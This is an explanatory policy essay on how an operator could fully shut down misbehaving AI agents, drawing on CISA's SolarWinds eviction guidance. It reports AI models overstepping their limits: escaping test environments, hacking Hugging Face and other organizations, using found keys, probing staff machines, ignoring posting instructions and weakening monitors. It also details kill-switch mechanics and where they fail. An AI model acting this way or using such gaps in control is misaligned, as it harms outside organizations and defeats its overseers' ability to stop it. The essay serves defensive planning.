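*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes break-ins by the company's own models. While OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI wants developers to use lessons from these incidents to improve how they train,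 monitor and secure agents, and how they respond when something goes wrong.

CISA's steps would fit Hugging Face's side of that incident with few changes, because Hugging Face had an intruder to remove. OpenAI also had to stop the intruder itself, which CISA never attempted. The 2021 evictions were meant to take away the SVR's access and left its officers free to try again. A complete AI shutdown means stopping every running instance of an AI system, every subordinate agent and scheduled task, and every usable copy. The step-by-step comparison below is inferred from CISA's guidance, which doesn't discuss AI shutdowns.

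### What staff would have to find

Suppose the benefits agency now runs AI agents on its own servers to check claims, draft letters and write code. All of them use one model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) the agency keeps as a large file. An agent then sends claimants' records to an outside website, and the agency decides to shut the whole system down.

Ending that agent's session would leave a good deal behind:

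| What may remain | How the AI system could continue | Closest equivalent in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Other running instances | The same model is working on other tasks | Malware on several machines |
| Subordinate agents | An agent started helpers that keep running without it | The Cobalt Strike loader that SUNBURST set up |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts a new agent at 2 a.m. | An altered scheduled task |
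| Issued keys | A program that still holds a key keeps reading the claims database | A stolen password or signing key |
| Saved instructions | A new agent reads an old agent's notes and resumes the work | Router settings that take effect at the next restart |
| Copies of the weights | Someone loads the model on another computer | None |

Subordinate agents are easy to overlook because starting them can be a normal part of the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work unsupervised for very long periods. In one test, the model opened a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside its own session and gave the inner session a setting the task did not require. OpenAI judged this a minor incident. For a shutdown, staff would need to know whether the inner session stops when the outer one does.

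The trust boundary becomes everything the agents' credentials can reach. In another of those tests, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without good reason, began connecting to the same user's other live machines. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines but failed. A map of the systems the task required would have left out the machines the model entered. Staff should therefore map what an agent's account is allowed to open, as with the backup account on the Orion server.

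Agents can also pick up credentials that their operator never gave them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys and used them to get government data, though they collected only public information. OpenAI could not have found those keys in its records of the credentials it had issued.

Conversely, a published access token can remain usable after every agent has stopped. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone who has seen a published token can use it until someone cancels it.

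Staff can apply CISA's transitive mapping here, starting from the agents' keys, including any they found or published.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

The agency owns the servers and started most of the agents itself, so it can begin with lists of them, an advantage that CISA's readers lacked.

Suppose staff record each agent task in a registry, and a separate service, the credential issuer, gives tasks their keys. At the time of the shutdown, the registry lists 300 tasks and the issuer shows 340. Staff match the two lists and find 280 tasks on both:

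| | On the issuer's list | Missing from the issuer's list |
|---|---|---|
| **In the registry** | 280 | 20 |
| **Missing from the registry** | 60 | Unknown |

That makes 360 known tasks. Staff can estimate the unknown number by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then sees what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the registry includes 280 of the issuer's 340 tasks, or about 82 percent. If it includes the same share of all tasks, the total is:

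300 × 340 / 280 ≈ 364

So about four tasks are missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that a task missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other. In practice, it is often more likely. For example, an employee who starts an agent on a test server with a personal key bypasses both the registry and the issuer. Forty such tasks would appear on neither list, so the estimate would still be 364 when the true number was above 400.

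Another invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose an organization has 300 official tasks, each with a 90 percent chance of being on each list, and 100 unofficial ones, each with a 10 percent chance. On average:

- Each list contains 280 tasks: 270 official and 10 unofficial.
- The two lists have 244 tasks in common.
- Staff know of 316 tasks and estimate a total of 280 × 280 / 244, or about 321.

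They would have missed 84 tasks, nearly all of them unofficial, while thinking they had missed five. Unofficial tasks are also the most likely to have unusual permissions and nobody watching them.

Matching errors also distort the result. If staff miss ten of the 280 matches because the two lists use different names, they count 370 known tasks and estimate 378. The lists must also describe the same moment, since agents can start other agents within seconds, so staff should block new tasks before copying either list.

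A better check is for staff to pick 50 of the agency's servers at random and examine everything running on them, whether or not anyone registered it. If they find 25 agent tasks and only 22 are among the known 360, the lists cover about 88 percent of tasks, which suggests a total of about 409. With so small a sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 370 to 520. This method still misses agents on computers the agency does not know it has.

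An estimate well above the number of known tasks is good evidence that the lists are missing some, but a close match is only weak evidence that they are complete.

The table also helps staff choose how to stop each group. Canceling every key from the issuer removes the access those keys gave 340 tasks, including the 60 that nobody registered. It may not affect the 20 tasks that appear only in the registry, which either need no key or got one elsewhere, or most tasks missing from both lists. For those, the agency has to stop the machines or cut their connections.

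### How OpenAI stops a job it knows about

OpenAI has built a system for stopping jobs quickly in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research workload that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A report on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the process:

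1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

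The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. This resembles CISA's replacement of whole classes of credentials because it can stop jobs without anyone identifying them individually. By November 2026 the arrangement covered all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced ("frontier") models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. The models OpenAI offers to the public run on different infrastructure with separate shutdown procedures.

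Control Room controls requests for model output, so it would not affect a model running on a computer that doesn't check for permission. It also might not stop an ordinary program that an agent started earlier, such as a script copying files, because the program no longer needs the model. Staff at the benefits agency would have to end those programs directly on the servers.

### The time before anyone decides

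The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

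OpenAI therefore knew which job to stop, but stopping it still took up to two hours and 48 minutes. An agent that takes one action every five seconds can take seven actions in 35 seconds and about 2,000 in two hours and 48 minutes.

OpenAI had set its targets for this stage in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had to pause the run if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These targets allow up to an hour before the pause, about 100 times as long as Control Room takes to carry one out. On September 20, OpenAI met the target for the alert but missed the one for the pause.

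OpenAI now trains its models offline. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers models from research through use by staff to public release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nobody has to decide whether to stop the job for this one clear kind of violation. Most other signs of trouble are more ambiguous, so somebody will probably still have to judge them.

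### Jobs nobody knew about

A fast halt does not help if nobody has noticed the job that needs stopping. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. By September there was probably no job left to stop, and the government could only try to find out what the agent had done.

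Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. Those organizations needed to know what the agents had accessed, and they could not have learned that from a halt alone.

Keeping agents offline, as OpenAI now does during training, helps prevent such actions, including ones no monitor would flag. Staff still need records to find out what earlier agents did. If an operator kept poor logs, it may have to assume, as with the SolarWinds intrusions, that its agents reached more than the logs show.

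### Cutting off first

CISA had agencies spend weeks mapping the intruder's access before they disconnected. An operator shutting down AI agents should usually stop them first and map their access afterward. The case for waiting was largely that an intruder who keeps one foothold can restore the others, and that a partial cleanup may warn the intruder. An operator that can stop everything on its own hardware at once does not have to begin with a partial cleanup.

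The delay is also riskier with an AI agent. The think tank's intruder worked mostly in weekly operations, so defenders could study it for several days between thefts. An agent might send out an entire database in that time.

Most of what remains after an AI shutdown will probably be there by accident, such as a forgotten nightly job or a test server an employee left running. A forgotten job will not hide when staff stop another one, so finding it a day later does little harm if staff have already cut its connections. Accidents can still do harm. In OpenAI's tests of its long-running model, when the model's commands got stuck, it issued one that could have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

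Some agents have also weakened or worked around the monitoring meant to catch them, so an operator can't assume that everything left behind is harmless. This is another reason to stop everything first, before an agent can respond.

Stopping AI agents before investigating them need not destroy evidence. Many agents run on virtual machines, simulated computers that staff can suspend with their memory intact. Analysts can then examine that memory for as long as they like. In 2021, agencies had no way to pause the SVR's officers mid-operation and inspect their notes.

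For the benefits agency, the order might be:

1. Block new tasks and turn off every timer.
2. Refuse all requests for model output.
3. Suspend every machine that runs an agent or a program an agent started.
4. Cancel the agents' keys and their right to obtain new ones.
5. Cut those machines' network connections.
6. Compare the lists, examine the suspended machines and look for anything still running.

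The first five steps could take minutes if the agency had prepared and tested them, and a separate team could cut the connections at the same time. The last step might take weeks.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company slowed its work after the Hugging Face incident and signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and halted research workloads that could run code or reach outside networks, then reviewed those workloads one at a time.

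CISA's sequence still makes sense against a thief who is running a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. The operator cannot switch that copy off, and the thief may react if investigators reveal too much too soon. The operator should still stop its own agents immediately and investigate the theft quietly.

### Canceling keys at the source

Replacing one agent's key may achieve little, because many systems automatically issue a new one when the old one expires or stops working. Staff have to go to the issuer and remove the agents' right to receive keys. Like the two krbtgt resets in Active Directory, this makes the service that grants access stop accepting anything based on the old arrangement.

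Temporary keys can keep working after staff cancel the agents' rights. Suppose the agency's issuer gives agents keys that last an hour, and the claims database accepts any unexpired key without checking with the issuer. If staff cancel the agents' rights at noon, a key issued at 11:59 works until 12:59. The agency could make the database reject all keys issued before noon, or disconnect the database for an hour. Setting shorter key lifetimes in advance would reduce the problem, but the agents would then stop whenever the issuer had an outage.

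If an agent has found another organization's developer key, as OpenAI's agents did, only that organization can cancel it, so agency staff should search the agents' logs and saved files for credentials and tell whoever issued each one. The Hugging Face attack involved compromised accounts at four services, according to TechSpot, so a single incident could require contacting several companies.

### Checking that offline means offline

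Isolation is the main protection against agents that appear on neither list, and it must withstand a system that may test it repeatedly. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. In one case, it found a weakness in its isolated environment after an hour.

Repairs made after one AI escape may not prevent another. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the September escape followed OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for all its most capable models, though it could have stopped only the one that escaped.

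OpenAI also rebuilt its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an offline setup with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the setup, and they found ways out that its staff could then close. This test is more demanding than anything in CISA's guidance, which did not ask agencies to attack their own disconnected networks. However, a stronger model might find ways out that these models missed.

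The benefits agency could run a simpler version before an emergency by disconnecting a group of servers and asking an outside team to try to reach the internet from them. A cloud service would need its own test, because AI agents running there stay online after the agency disconnects its building.

### Copies outside the operator's reach

Replacing a stolen password works because another computer checks the password. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without passing such a check, much as an intruder who steals the Windows backup key can use it indefinitely.

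How completely the benefits agency can shut down its AI depends on where the model's weights came from. If the agency downloaded a publicly available model, it can delete its own copies and stop its own agents, but the same model will keep running elsewhere. The shutdown can then be complete only within the agency's own systems. A developer that has never released its weights has a better chance of a complete shutdown, but it has to account for backups, researchers' copies and any copies held by cloud providers.

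If the operator encrypts every stored copy in advance and holds the only keys, destroying the keys makes all those copies useless, including any that staff have forgotten. Destroying the keys has no effect on a copy that somebody saved without encryption, or on a model already loaded into a computer's memory.

One case from OpenAI shows how quickly information gets out of an operator's control. The company had told its long-running model to post the results of a programming competition only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The competition's instructions called for a public entry on GitHub, and the model posted one there, describing a harmless technique for training a small model. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other competitors had already read it, and nobody could take the information back. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's model.

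An operator therefore needs other organizations' help with anything outside its own systems. OpenAI wants governments to require security from developers, services that run models, businesses that build on models, and users. That could make outside copies easier to find and stop if the people holding them obey the rules, but a thief would not.

### Planning where the agents cannot read

CISA told agencies to plan the eviction over channels the intruder could not read. An agency shutting down its AI agents may have deliberately given them access to the channels its staff would use for planning. Its letter-drafting agent reads a shared mailbox, its coding agent can open the repository that contains the shutdown scripts, and an AI note-taker may join the meeting in which managers discuss the shutdown. Staff might also ask one of the agents to help write the plan.

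A separate communication channel would also work for an AI shutdown, provided staff connect no AI tools to it. Secrecy probably matters less than it did against the SVR, because a forgotten nightly job does not read email and an agent has little time to respond to a halt that takes seconds. But the precaution takes little effort, and some leftover agents may be less passive than a nightly job.

Preventing agents from changing the shutdown controls matters more. If the coding agent can edit the shutdown scripts, it could break them while fixing something else. Staff should keep the scripts, and the accounts that run them, where the agents cannot access them. They should also test the scripts regularly, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September.

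### A clean copy of the wrong model

Staff can wipe the agency's servers, as CISA advised for altered computers, and restore the system from a backup made before the incident. They also need to check the agents' saved notes and instructions, or delete them all. Otherwise, a new agent might read "finish sending the records" in an old file and resume sending them.

Restoring the model is harder because the fault may be in the weights. Wiping a hacked computer removes what the intruder added, but a fresh copy of the same model will behave as the last one did in the same situation. TechSpot reported that after the September escape, OpenAI decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new training run with changes to alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The benefits agency could not train a replacement, so it would have to switch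 to another model or give the old one less access.

### Deciding to restart

CISA let senior leaders decide when to reconnect, based on their confidence in the work. OpenAI used much the same standard in September, when it promised to resume training "only when we are confident" that it had more safeguards in place, according to Condon. Before resuming, it planned to validate its fixes and have testers attack them.

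OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear power companies write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. CISA's guidance did not require a safety case, but even an imperfect one would give leaders specific claims to question.

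An AI operator can also test new safeguards by running the model again in situations where it misbehaved, whereas agencies in 2021 could not have the SVR repeat its intrusion. OpenAI did this with a small set of recreated situations before restoring access to its long-running model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

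OpenAI could not reproduce each situation exactly in the replays, and the model might behave differently the second time. The replays also covered only known kinds of misbehavior, so, like CISA's checks on finished tasks, they could expose a bad fix more easily than they could rule out remaining problems.

The benefits agency can restart gradually. It might bring back five letter-drafting tasks with no internet access, watch them for two weeks and then add more. If something goes wrong in those two weeks, only five tasks are running. The agencies CISA advised were less able to restart gradually because reconnecting a network to the internet exposes many machines at once.

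### When people depend on the agents

A complete shutdown may stop work that people need. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each day and AI agents handle them all, while staff working by hand can handle 1,500. After five days without agents, 42,500 claims are waiting. If the agents return with capacity for 12,000 a day, clearing the backlog takes about three weeks.

CISA's exception to full disconnection is harder to justify for AI agents that share a model. Malware on one server may not have spread to the next, but if a fault in the weights makes one agent send out private records, every other agent has the same fault, although some may lack the access or the circumstances to act on it. An agency could more safely keep a few essential tasks running on a different model with its own keys, or on older software that uses no AI.

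An operator also has to decide what to do about AI that protects the network. OpenAI's monitors are models too, so an operator that turned off every model at once would lose the tools that might reveal an agent still running. A sensible plan would keep the monitors on until staff had stopped everything else and had ordinary logs and human analysts ready to take over.

The agency can prepare for most of this in advance. It can decide which claims to pay first, keep enough trained staff to pay them by hand, and spend a day each year working without the agents. An operator that has never done this may hesitate to order a shutdown, and OpenAI's experience in September suggests that far more time could be lost to hesitation than to the halt itself.
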